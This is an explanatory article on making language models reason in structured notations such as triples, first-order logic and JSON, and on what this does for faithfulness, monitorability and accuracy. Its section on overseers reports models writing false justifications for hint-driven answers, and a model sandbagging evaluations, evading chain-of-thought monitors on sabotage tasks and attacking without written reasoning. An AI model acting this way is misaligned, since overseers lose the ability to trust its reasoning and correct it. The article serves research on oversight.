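# Making language models reason in structured symbolic notation: what it does for transparency and for accuracy

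## What it means to make a model reason in a structured notation

A language model such as ChatGPT or Claude usually works through a hard question in ordinary prose before it answers. Researchers call this intermediate text a *chain of thought*. They can also make the model write it in a notation with fixed syntax, such as lists of facts, records of an object's properties, logical formulas or lines that resemble computer code. The result is a *structured trace*. An *explicit state* is a part of the trace that records what is currently true in a situation and changes as the reasoning goes on. Researchers hope that such a trace will be easier for people and programs to read, check and correct than prose. However, the trace may not reflect how the model reached its answer, and a model that has to write in an unfamiliar notation may get more answers wrong.

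A language model is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again. Each run, called a forward pass, goes through a fixed number of layers however hard the question is, which limits how many steps of computation the network can do in sequence to produce one token.

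*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) explains why that limit matters by treating reasoning as a search. The reasoner computes a first state s₁ = f₁(x) from the input x, then s₂ = f₂(s₁), and so on, until some test H(x, sₖ) shows that it has reached the goal. Both the choice of the next operation and the number of steps k depend on earlier results. A single forward pass can carry out a fixed sequence of operations, but it cannot continue for as long as the problem requires. Writing out the steps gets around this because each token the model writes goes back in as input, so the model can store a partial result in the text and start from it in the next pass. The paper cites a theorem by Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showing that, in an idealised case, a transformer (the network design behind most current language models) that may write t(n) tokens on an input of length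 n can simulate any computation of t(n) steps. The theorem concerns what such a network could do with the right weights, and a trained model may fall well short of it.

The benefit of writing out steps depends on the task. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, trained small models on arithmetic word problems. A version of Llama-3.2-1B trained to answer immediately got 30.1% right, while a version trained to write its steps first got 59.4%. On PrOntoQA, a set of puzzles about which category an entity belongs to, the same two approaches scored 99.8% and 99.6%, so writing the steps didn't help. Stronger models can also do more without written steps. According to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, could solve mathematics problems that take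 a strong student about 40 minutes with no written working. Earlier models could only solve problems that take up to about 6 minutes.

A model that can reach an answer without writing steps can also write steps and reach the answer some other way. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) defines the *faithfulness* of stated reasoning as the degree to which it causes the prediction and doesn't merely accompany it. Two studies from 2023 are the usual reference points. As Somov and colleagues describe them, Turpin and colleagues (2023) hid cues in the input and checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned them, while Lanham and colleagues (2023) altered the reasoning text to see whether the answer depended on it. The first method can reveal influences that the reasoning leaves out, and the second can reveal reasoning that has no influence on the answer.

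In April 2025, Anthropic researchers tested whether models mention the hidden hints they use, as the Brazilian magazine Exame recounts in *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). The company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. When the researchers rewarded the models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints, the models often wrote false justifications for those answers. The 25% figure is not the share of honest reasoning, because a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them, as Zaman and Srivastava replied in July 2026. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures.

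### One story in four notations

Someone puts a key in a red box, then moves it to a blue box. Where is the key? In prose a model might write:

> The key starts in the red box. Then it goes to the blue box, so it is no longer in the red one. The key is in the blue box.

People can follow this easily, and the word "so" marks an inference, but a program will have more trouble. The syntax doesn't distinguish the fact that held at the start from the one that holds at the end, and a writer can skip a step in prose without leaving a visible gap.

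A *triple* is a fact in the form subject, relation, object. In triples the story becomes a series of edits to a set of facts:

```
step 1   add      (key, in, red box)
step 2   delete   (key, in, red box)
         add      (key, in, blue box)
```

The explicit state is the set of triples that remains after each step, and the answer to the question is in the triple that starts with "key, in". Each change now has its own line. If the model omits the deletion, the set gives the key two locations. A very short program can detect this contradiction if it includes the rule that a key has only one location at a time. The triples don't contain this rule, so the program's author has to add it. The triples don't keep a history either, so the final set doesn't show that the key was ever in the red box.

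An *attribute-value list* gives each property of an object a value:

```
after step 1   key: {location: red box}
after step 2   key: {location: blue box}
```

Location has a single slot here, and the new value overwrites the old one, so the model can't forget to delete the old location. The two records show different locations but not the move between them. Because the list groups facts by object, answering "what is in the red box?" requires searching every object's record.

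*First-order logic* is a formal language with predicates, variables and quantifiers, in which the validity of every inference has an exact definition. With a number for the time at the end of each fact, the story looks like this:

```
In(key, red, 1)
Move(key, red, blue, 1)
∀x ∀a ∀b ∀t ( In(x,a,t) ∧ Move(x,a,b,t) → In(x,b,t+1) )
-------------------------------------------------------
In(key, blue, 2)
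```

The long line is a general rule: for every object x, places a and b and time t, if x is in a at t and moves from a to b at t, then x is in b at t+1. When the key, the two boxes and the number 1 replace the variables, the conclusion under the line follows, and a proof checker can confirm it mechanically. Unlike the other notations, this one shows why the key ended up where it did. It also preserves earlier facts, because In(key, red, 1) stays true whatever happens later.

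This precision takes work, however. Proving that the key is *not* in the red box at time 2 requires two more premises, that nothing is in two places at once and that the boxes are distinct. If a coin was also in the red box at time 1, nothing above implies that it is still there at time 2. That conclusion requires a rule that things stay where they are unless something moves them. Such rules are hard to state for realistic situations, a difficulty logicians call the frame problem. Triples and attribute-value lists avoid it by convention, because an entry stays until someone deletes or overwrites it.

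All the formal versions leave out the step of interpreting the English. If the story had been "Anna took the key from the box and polished it", the model would have had to interpret "it" as either the key or the box before writing anything in the notation. The notation would record that choice but not the ambiguity, so a misreading would look as tidy as a correct reading.

### Ways of compelling a model

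The easiest way to make a model use a notation is to ask for it. An instruction such as "write every change as a triple" requires no access to the model's workings, but nothing forces the model to comply. Until recently, models were bad at following instructions about their own reasoning text. In OpenAI's tests, which Financial Express reports in *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed instructions to modify its reasoning in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%, for reasoning chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens. Those figures cover instructions to modify reasoning in general, and the rates for triples or logic could be quite different. Some models also reason in a separate text before they reply, so a user who asks for triples in the reply may receive a neat summary of reasoning that took place in prose.

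A request to use a notation works better when the prompt includes a few solved problems with traces in that notation, because the model tends to continue the pattern. The examples also settle details that would be tedious to describe, such as whether to write "red box" or "red_box". The model can still slip out of the notation late in a long trace.

Constrained decoding does prevent malformed output. At each step of generation, a program blocks every token that the notation's grammar doesn't allow and redistributes the blocked tokens' probability among the rest. After "(key, in,", for example, the grammar might allow only the names of boxes. The output is then certain to be well formed if the model finishes it, but it can still be wrong. "Red box" and "blue box" are both names of boxes, so the grammar allows either one, wherever the key actually is. A stricter grammar could track the story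 and allow only the right box, but then the grammar would be solving the problem instead of the model.

In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on problems whose solutions use the notation, and the model learns to use it without being prompted. If the training rewards well-formed reasoning traces and correct answers separately, nothing in it makes the answer depend on the trace.

The last option is for the model to write down the facts and rules and pass them to a *solver*, an external program such as a theorem prover, which computes the answer. This ordering of methods from weak to strong is only approximate. Constrained decoding enforces syntax more strictly than fine-tuning, which can still let through a malformed line, but fine-tuning changes more of how the model works. Developers can also combine these methods.

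With a solver, a separate program computes the next step, applying the rule the same way every time. In the other methods on the list, the model computes it. When the model writes "delete (key, in, red box)", it is predicting likely text, as it does with any other line, and can be wrong in the same ways. Some methods fall in between. For example, the model might write only that the key moves to the blue box, while an ordinary program keeps the table of locations and updates it.

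If a solver does the computation and works correctly, any error must come from what the model gave it, such as a fact about the wrong box. If the model computes everything, it can also make a mistake in getting from a correct structure to the answer. Somov and colleagues observed that this makes faithfulness harder to test, because a model may fill in a grading checklist correctly and then give a score that doesn't match it, just because the addition is difficult. When they had models pass their checklists to a tool that did the calculation, the failure to follow changes in the checklist largely disappeared.

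### Four things "interpretable" can mean

Someone who calls a structured trace interpretable might mean that a person can read it, that a program can check it, that the answer depends on it, or that it matches the model's internal state (the pattern of numerical activity inside the network as it runs). A trace can have some of these properties without the others.

Suppose a model tends to answer "where is it?" questions with the last place mentioned in the story. It writes the triples for the key story correctly and answers "blue box". A person finds the trace clear, and a program confirms that each deletion removes a triple that was present and that the answer agrees with the final set. But the model answered from habit and didn't use the triples. To detect this, one has to edit the trace, for example by changing the last triple to (key, in, red box) while leaving the story alone, and then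 have the model finish. If it still answers "blue box", the answer didn't depend on the trace. Somov and colleagues made edits of this kind with twelve models and concluded that written structures work as "influential context rather than stable causal mediators", meaning that they affect the answer but don't reliably determine it.

Whether the answer depends on the trace is also separate from whether the trace matches the model's internal state. Given the doctored triple, a model might answer "red box" while its internal activity still represents the key as being in the blue one. The answer then depends on a trace that doesn't match the internal state. Given the original triples, the model with the habit might well represent the key's location correctly, in agreement with the trace, but still take its answer from the last words of the story.

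A notation can provide readability and checkability by itself because both are properties of the text, whereas dependence and internal match are properties of the process that produced the text. Two models could write identical triples, with one reading its answer off the last triple and the other ignoring the triples altogether. A checker that looks only at the text could not tell the models apart, and a stricter grammar wouldn't help, since both would satisfy it. A correct answer doesn't establish dependence or internal match either. Nwadike and colleagues point out that a model may succeed on a benchmark because it was trained on the same questions, which is part of their case for judging reasoning by the faithfulness and validity of its steps.

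A fixed syntax makes it easier to test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. Somov and colleagues observe that free prose is full of repetition and stylistic filler. An experimenter who changes one sentence may therefore leave the same claim in another. In a checklist or a set of triples, each edit can have exactly one correct effect on the answer. With a solver, the answer necessarily depends on the structure, because a program computes it from that structure. But how the model translates the English into formulas stays as hidden as before.

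### Why overseers of AI systems care

Companies now let models act as agents, which use tools and carry out long tasks with little supervision. A common safeguard, described in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), is to have a second model review the agent's actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them. How well this can work depends on the agent's *monitorability*, which AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well one can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is functioning as intended. For example, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model that writes in its chain of thought that it intends to cheat is more monitorable than one that leaves this out.

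Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended reading models' chains of thought as a promising form of oversight, but warned that it would miss some misbehaviour and asked developers to consider how their decisions might damage it. In March 2026, models' poor control over their chains of thought was still somewhat reassuring, and OpenAI published a piece titled *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*.

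Six months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that monitorability had decreased relative to GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling its own chain of thought and less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitors, it could underperform on evaluations without detection, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI notes that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It has seen no evidence of reasoning concealed inside innocent-looking text, and it reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions overall. It still calls for auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

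Later reports also suggest that models are becoming harder to monitor. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), researchers measured how much models can do without written steps and how well models can control the steps they write. The researchers call these measures imperfect proxies, but they expect monitoring to become harder as models scale. GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, at evading chain-of-thought monitors in some tests, according to passages of OpenAI's system card that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues summarized AISI's own testing in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026). They reported that many of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

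Reading the reasoning can make a monitor worse. Exame reports a simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI's documentation doesn't explain the difference or give the number of records. In other studies, the reasoning text helped monitors catch problems that the actions alone didn't reveal. One possible explanation for the simulation's result is that fluent prose made the violations seem justified. If so, a bare list of facts and state changes might do less harm, because it leaves less room for justification. This is a guess that would need to be tested with structured traces.

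A model that writes its reasoning in triples on request can control its reasoning text, and OpenAI treats that ability as a bad sign. Requiring a notation gives an overseer a trace that a program can check, but the same ability could let the model leave something out of that trace.

A notation also cannot expose reasoning that a model never writes down. Financial Express reports that Astra, at its highest reasoning settings, successfully carried out some simulated attacks without writing any reasoning, leaving only tool calls in the record. Some designs, such as the looped transformers Astra uses, deliberately move reasoning out of text. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra's own legibility than about the precedent, because other companies might extend the approach until a model's reasoning steps were completely opaque. It is less clear how opaque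 such models must be. Dilgren and Wiegreffe studied two methods that replace written steps with internal vectors. On arithmetic problems that the models answered correctly, they could recover the expected chain of steps from those vectors in up to 65–93% of cases. However, the models were very small by current standards, and the method worked less well on wrong answers, which an overseer would most want to understand.

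## What theory says a restricted notation can cost

*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) proves that constraining a model's output to a strict enough grammar leaves it unable to solve problems that it could solve if it wrote freely. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves that constraining an answer never makes the correct answer less likely, as long as the prompt, the reasoning and the expected format stay the same. Both results can be true because they compare the constrained model with different alternatives.

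### A blocked word

Suppose a model has just read an arithmetic problem whose answer is 17, and gives these probabilities to its first token:

| First token | Probability | If only numbers may appear |
|---|---|---|
| "First", which begins a reasoning step | 0.90 | 0 |
| "17", the correct answer | 0.04 | 0.04 / 0.10 = 0.40 |
| "12", a wrong answer | 0.06 | 0.06 / 0.10 = 0.60 |

The decoding program blocks "First" and scales up the remaining 0.10 of probability until it sums to 1. If the program always picks the most probable token, it now outputs 12. If it samples, it outputs 12 in 60% of cases. Before the blocking, 12 was already more probable than 17 by three to two. The blocking forced the model to answer before it had worked on the problem.

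A grammar that accepts reasoning steps followed by a number removes this problem. "First" keeps its probability of 0.90, and the model works through the problem before it writes a number. If it then gives 17 a probability of 0.95, sampling produces 17 with probability 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.04 = 0.895, and the output still ends in a well-formed number. The 0.95 is an assumption about how well the model reasons, and it could be lower if the grammar required the steps to be in triples or logic.

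### When the grammar leaves no room for steps

Banerjee and colleagues proved a general version of this. Complexity theorists use circuits of threshold gates, which check whether enough of their inputs are 1, to describe what a fixed number of layers can compute in one forward pass. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that such circuits can solve when their depth is constant and their size grows only polynomially with input length. Earlier work had shown that a circuit of this kind can reproduce a single forward pass.

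Proposition 3.1 in the paper concerns grammars that accept only a finite set of outputs, such as "yes" and "no". The longest output has a fixed number of tokens, N, so the model makes at most N forward passes, however long the question is. If a circuit of depth C can reproduce one pass, N of them stacked have depth N × C, which doesn't grow with the input either. Blocking the tokens that the grammar forbids adds only a multiplication by zeros and ones. The constrained model therefore can't solve any problem outside TC⁰.

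One such problem is deciding whether a directed graph contains a path from one point to another, like checking whether one can drive between two addresses in a city of one-way streets. The answer is a single token, but finding it may take many steps. Most complexity theorists believe that TC⁰ is smaller than the class NL. If they are right, no model with a fixed number of layers can immediately give the correct answer for graphs of every size.

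Keeping track of a changing situation can also be too hard. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) gives the example of combining a long series of rearrangements of five objects, which is probably outside TC⁰. A transformer can do it if it writes a number of steps proportional to the length of the series.

Proposition 3.1 assumes deterministic decoding and numerical precision that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. It also concerns inputs of unlimited length, so a model could still be right about every graph it is given in practice. For structured notations, the most important assumption is that the set of outputs is finite. The proposition therefore applies to a form with five slots filled from fixed lists. It does not cover a notation that allows any number of triples, since the set of possible outputs is then infinite, and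 Banerjee and colleagues leave open whether their limit extends to any grammars of that kind.

### How much room is enough

The remedy in Banerjee and colleagues' paper is to replace the answer grammar G with an augmented grammar:

```
Gₐ → R G
```

A valid output now consists of a reasoning string R followed by an answer that G accepts. Proposition 3.3 concerns Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on tapes one step at a time. It applies to any Turing machine whose outputs G accepts and which halts after t(n) steps on an input of length n, where t is a polynomial. For each such machine, some transformer with a fixed number of layers can simulate those steps in t(n) tokens while obeying Gₐ, then write the machine's output.

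Each token of the reasoning string in this proof comes from a finite list and records the machine's state, the symbols at its current positions on the tapes and the direction it moves on each tape. In this construction, from Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), the transformer writes down only the changes to the tapes and finds what a position now contains by looking back for the most recent change there. This is much like the list of added and deleted triples in the story of the key. A transformer can therefore do any polynomial-time computation in a very rigid notation, if the notation can record the intermediate results and the string can be long enough.

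Merrill and Sabharwal also worked out how the number of steps affects what a transformer can compute. If the number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the transformer gains little and, under standard assumptions, still can't solve the path problem. With linearly many steps, it can simulate any finite automaton, a machine that reads its input once and is always in one of finitely many states. Quadratically many steps are enough for the path problem, and with polynomially many, transformers can solve exactly the problems that Turing machines can solve in polynomial time. A grammar that allows only a few lines of reasoning may therefore still be too restrictive.

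These constructions use an idealised form of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws information from earlier tokens. Each part of the mechanism gives equal weight to the positions it selects and none to the others. The constructions also need small changes to how standard transformers normalise their internal values and to which tokens each position can use.

### Why constraining the answer does no harm

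Nguyen and colleagues start from a prompt x and a reasoning trace R that the model has already written. The correct answer Y* is a sequence of T tokens. At each position t along that sequence, let Zₜ be the total probability that the model gives to the tokens the grammar allows. Blocking the others divides the probability of each allowed token by Zₜ, so for the whole answer:

```
P_constrained(Y* | x, R) = P(Y* | x, R) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)
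```

No Zₜ can exceed 1, so the correct answer can't become less likely. It becomes more likely if the grammar blocks any token with positive probability at any step in generating that answer. The proof requires the grammar to allow the correct answer, since otherwise the answer's probability under the constraint is zero.

In the arithmetic example, R is empty and Z is 0.10, so the probability of 17 rises from 0.04 to 0.40. The probability of 12 also rises tenfold. The added probability comes from responses that begin with "First", which count as failures here because the expected format is a bare number. The constraint therefore helps a great deal in this comparison. The result in *CRANE* concerns a different comparison, between a model that must answer at once (0.40) and one that may reason first (0.895).

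Nguyen and colleagues divide constraints into three classes. A format constraint enforces the shape of the output, such as a pair of braces around the answer. A validity constraint rules out answers that can't be right, for example by requiring an integer from 0 to 999. A reasoning constraint limits the reasoning the model may write, and the no-harm result doesn't cover it because R is no longer fixed. They conclude that a reasoning constraint has an indeterminate effect on accuracy if it removes some good traces and some bad ones. A requirement to reason in triples or first-order logic is a reasoning constraint, so the no-harm result doesn't cover it either.

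The proof's conditions match real use well when a developer lets the model reason in prose and constrains only the final answer. They don't hold when the developer is choosing between prose and a notation, because the prompt has to change and the model will write different reasoning. They also don't hold when one grammar covers both the reasoning and the answer. Nguyen and colleagues give an example in which a model was asked for a single record with a field for its reasoning, but wrote a long worked explanation before the record. A grammar that enforced the record from the start would have blocked that explanation.

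Their scoring is also stricter than many applications require. They count a correct record as a failure if the model puts it inside a code block, even though a program could easily extract it. They admit this may seem harsh, but argue that a developer who accepts such outputs should write a grammar that allows them. In code generation, *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) likewise found that the effect of a constraint depends on how well it matches the target language. When the match was good, the small Gemma-2-2B benefited more than the much larger Qwen-2.5-32B.

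### Getting trapped by an early token

Even when constraining a model's output makes a correct answer more likely, it can make a wrong answer even more likely. Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* with a grammar that accepts the string 00000 and all sixteen five-digit binary strings that start with 1. They asked the model Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct for a binary string ending in 1. About 90% of its strings ended in 1 without constraints, but only 30% did when the grammar was enforced.

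The problem starts at the first digit, where the model gives 0 and 1 about equal probability and the grammar allows both. After a 0, the only valid output is 00000, to which the model assigns an extremely low probability. The program can't go back and change the first digit, so it writes 00000 anyway. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) works out a simpler case, in which a model assigns equal probability to all seventeen valid strings. Each should come up one time in seventeen, but token blocking produces 00000 half the time.

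Ideally, constrained decoding would preserve the relative probabilities that the model gives to complete valid outputs. To do this, the program would have to multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model, continuing without constraints, would then produce a valid output. Park and colleagues call this chance *expected future grammaticality*. Ordinary blocking treats it as 1 whenever a valid continuation exists, even if the model would almost never write one. According to *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026), the size of the distortion depends on how much this chance varies among the allowed tokens. A notation should therefore cause less distortion if few allowed tokens are likely to lead the model to an invalid output.

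This is consistent with the no-harm proof, which compares the constrained model with the unconstrained one. Blocking makes each valid string more likely, but it raises the probability of 00000 far more than that of the others. Ordinary blocking can make the correct answer less likely than it would be under ideal constrained decoding.

Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, records how much probability earlier samples lost to invalid continuations and uses this to correct later ones. It approaches the ideal distribution as samples accumulate, but *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that it can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the model with the grammar enforced and rewards complete outputs. Neither approach would avoid the limit in Proposition 3.1, which applies to any decoding method that leaves no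 room for intermediate steps.

### What happened when they tested it

Banerjee and colleagues tested nine open models on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school-level word problems with variables in place of numbers, so that each answer is a formula. Their method, also called CRANE, lets the model write prose until it produces an opening marker, then enforces the grammar until the closing marker, after which the model can return to prose. The table gives the percentage of correct formulas.

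| Model | No steps, unconstrained | No steps, constrained | Steps, unconstrained | Steps, constrained formulas (CRANE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 21 | 22 | 26 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 36 | 35 | 37 | 39 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27 | 29 | 29 | 38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21 | 26 | 30 | 33 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 18 | 20 | 24 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 12 | 13 | 21 | 31 |
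| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 42 | 42 | 42 | 45 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 29 | 30 | 32 | 38 |
| QwQ-32B | 37 | 38 | 43 | 46 |

When the models wrote no steps, the grammar changed accuracy by −1 to +5 points, which is roughly what Nguyen and colleagues' proof predicts. Models that wrote unconstrained steps scored 0 to 8 points higher than those that gave constrained answers without steps, and CRANE did best in every row.

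In one problem, the task is to calculate the cost of hiring a vehicle when the first few hours are free and later hours cost more than the first paid one. The constrained model wrote a syntactically valid formula that charged for the free hours. When it reasoned freely, the model worked out the right pattern but used a time function outside the grammar. CRANE produced the correct formula in valid syntax.

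These results fit the idea behind Proposition 3.1 but don't test the proposition itself, because the grammar accepts formulas of any length, which makes its set of outputs infinite, and because the problems are short.

The paper's other benchmark was FOLIO, where the models had to translate 203 problems into first-order logic for a solver. The grammar allowed comments, which left some room for reasoning. For all three models, constrained decoding beat unconstrained chain of thought by 0.5 to 9 points, and CRANE beat both. Llama-3.1-8B scored 32% with unconstrained chain of thought, 39% with constrained decoding, and 46% with CRANE.

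Nguyen and colleagues tested ten open models with 1.7 to 27 billion parameters, and used an eleventh only to extract answers. In some runs, the model wrote its reasoning in a field of a record in JSON, a notation of labelled fields that programs use to exchange data. In others, it reasoned in prose and put only the answer in JSON. In the task below, the model has to join the last letters of four names. In the constrained runs, the output must follow the format and the answer must be exactly four letters.

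| Model | Reasoning in JSON, unconstrained | Reasoning in JSON, constrained | Prose, then JSON, unconstrained | Prose, then JSON, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 9.8 | 54.2 | 65.2 |
| Llama3-8B | 0 | 2.0 | 53.6 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.6 | 79.6 | 72.0 | 76.4 |
| Gemma2-9B | 0 | 43.8 | 42.5 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 90.4 | 93.3 | 93.9 | 95.7 |

Constraining helped in every pair, as the proof predicts for runs where the reasoning stays fixed. Format and validity constraints never lowered average accuracy in the paper's comparisons on this task, on a version with eight names, or on the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K.

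With constrained decoding on in both cases, Llama3-8B scored 2% when it reasoned in JSON and 71% when it reasoned in prose. Nguyen and colleagues attribute such gaps to the prompt and the expected format, not to the blocking of tokens. Whatever the cause, a developer who requires the notation gets the lower accuracy. The small models may also have reasoned less in JSON. Qwen3-1.7B wrote an average of 73 tokens when it reasoned in JSON, compared with 157 in prose. The strongest model lost little accuracy, and Qwen3-8B did slightly better in JSON.

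Some of the gains from constraining also have little to do with reasoning. Gemma2-9B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 0% to 86.7% when the grammar enforced the JSON record, but the scorer could parse only 0.2% of its unconstrained records. When Llama3-8B reasoned in prose before its JSON answer, enforcing the format alone did not change its accuracy of 53.6% on the four-name task, while also requiring exactly four letters raised it to 71%. In one sample, a model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a but then answered "oya", and the length requirement restored the missing letter.

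The experiments tested only one reasoning constraint, a mild one that forced the model to begin with "Let's think step by step". On problems from the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, this raised Qwen3.5-27B from 81.9% to 84.3% but lowered Qwen3.5-4B from 62.2% to 55.6%. The averages vary by several points between runs, so the individual changes are uncertain, but they are consistent with the paper's conclusion that a reasoning constraint can either raise or lower accuracy.

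### From what a model could express to what it does

Like Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem, Proposition 3.3 shows only what a transformer could do with the right weights. The proof uses weights designed for one Turing machine and a vocabulary that includes that machine's symbols. A pre-trained model may have seen a great deal of reasoning in prose and very little in the notation a developer chooses. We therefore can't tell from theory whether the 0.95 in the arithmetic example would hold after a switch to triples.

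In a small test, Nguyen and colleagues found that changing the vocabulary alone can lower accuracy. They asked four models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative", but blocked those words and allowed only alternatives such as "Favorable" and "Unsatisfactory". Accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 points compared with unconstrained decoding. The prompt still asked for the blocked words, which may account for part of the drop. A loss of expressive power can't explain the drop, since both sets of words can express the same two verdicts.

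## Experiments that change only the output format

To measure how much accuracy a trained model loses when it answers in a notation instead of prose, researchers give it the same problems twice, once asking for prose and once for the notation. Some papers call this loss a "format tax". Most experiments have used JSON, XML, which puts each piece of content between named tags, or YAML, which lays out labelled values on indented lines. Published results range from losses of more than 50 percentage points to gains of more than 10, and much of that spread comes from how the experimenters set up the comparison.

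In most of these experiments, a response to the story of the key would look something like this:

```
{"reasoning": "The key starts in the red box. Then it goes to the blue box.",
 "answer": "blue box"}
```

In these experiments, the model still reasons in prose and only has to put it in a labelled field, close the quotation marks and brackets, and write the answer in the right place. The experiments therefore measure how much accuracy the model loses from formatting its reasoning. Replacing the sentences with triples or formulas could reduce accuracy by more or less.

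### An early finding and the dispute over it

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared four ways of answering. The model could write prose, write prose and then convert it to a format, follow an instruction to use the format from the start, or answer in JSON mode. JSON mode, the strictest condition, is a setting that AI companies offer to make a model's output valid JSON. The main experiments used GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash, LLaMA 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, all weak by current standards.

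The reasoning tasks were GSM8K, joining the last letters of names, and tracking objects through swaps. Models usually scored lower under the stricter conditions, while writing prose first and then converting it did about as well as prose alone. On classification tasks, such as choosing one of 49 diseases for a patient, JSON mode was competitive and sometimes better. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored much higher with it on the diagnosis task. Tam and colleagues suggest that limiting the possible answers prevents mistakes in choosing among them.

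Part of the drop in reasoning performance came from the order of the output fields. In the last-letter task, all of GPT-3.5 Turbo's JSON-mode responses put the "answer" field before the "reason" field. Field order doesn't matter in JSON, but a model writes from left to right, so it generated the answer before any reasoning.

Broken output may explain another part of the drop in accuracy. When the prompt asked for JSON without naming the fields, Claude 3 Haiku scored 87.0% on GSM8K, about the same as in prose. When the prompt specified the fields, its average score fell to 23.4%, and scores varied widely with the prompt's wording. But a program could not parse about 60% of its JSON responses on GSM8K, so the drop may have had little to do with arithmetic. Parsing failures can't explain LLaMA 3 8B's result on the last-letter task, where it scored 38 points lower in JSON than in prose although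 only 0.15% of its JSON responses failed to parse.

In November 2024, .txt, the company that makes the constrained-decoding library Outlines, published Kurt's reply, *Say What You Mean*, on its blog. The company had a commercial interest in the question, but the criticisms are specific enough to check. Kurt pointed out that one JSON-mode prompt told the model to use "the tool" without describing any tool, mentioning JSON or naming the fields. Kurt also objected to using a second model to extract answers from the responses. One set of recorded prose responses scored 35% with a strict search pattern, 57% with the second model and 61% with a more flexible pattern, so the choice of parser alone changed the score by up to 26 points.

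Kurt reran the three reasoning tasks on LLaMA 3 8B with better prompts, and enforcing a structure raised accuracy from 77% to 78%, from 73% to 77%, and from 41% to 44%. Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, noticed that the "unstructured" prompts for the first two tasks also asked for JSON and gave examples in JSON. On those tasks, Kurt had therefore measured the effect of having a program enforce a format that the prompt already requested, but a developer choosing between prose and JSON needs to know the effect of changing the request itself.

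Castillo rewrote the prompts so that the model reasoned in ordinary text in the unstructured version. LLaMA 3 8B still did about as well with structure as without it. So did GPT-4o-mini on GSM8K and the last-letter task, but on the swapped-objects task it scored 95.1% in prose and between 79.7% and 89.8% with three ways of producing JSON. Adding three worked examples to the prompt widened the gap, with scores of 92.7% in prose and 62.6% to 69.5% in JSON. Of the three tasks, the swapped-objects task most resembles keeping an explicit state, since the model has to update who holds what after each swap.

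### Asking for a format and enforcing it

Kurt's disagreement with Tam and colleagues left open whether the damage comes from requesting a format in the prompt or from blocking tokens during decoding. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated the two by running the same format-requesting prompts with and without constrained decoding. They tested ten models on competition mathematics (MATH-500), graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) and logic puzzles about matching people to attributes (ZebraLogic), using JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. For the six open-weight models, the table gives average accuracy in prose and the change from that in points, over the three tasks and four formats.

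| Model | Prose | Format requested | Format requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |

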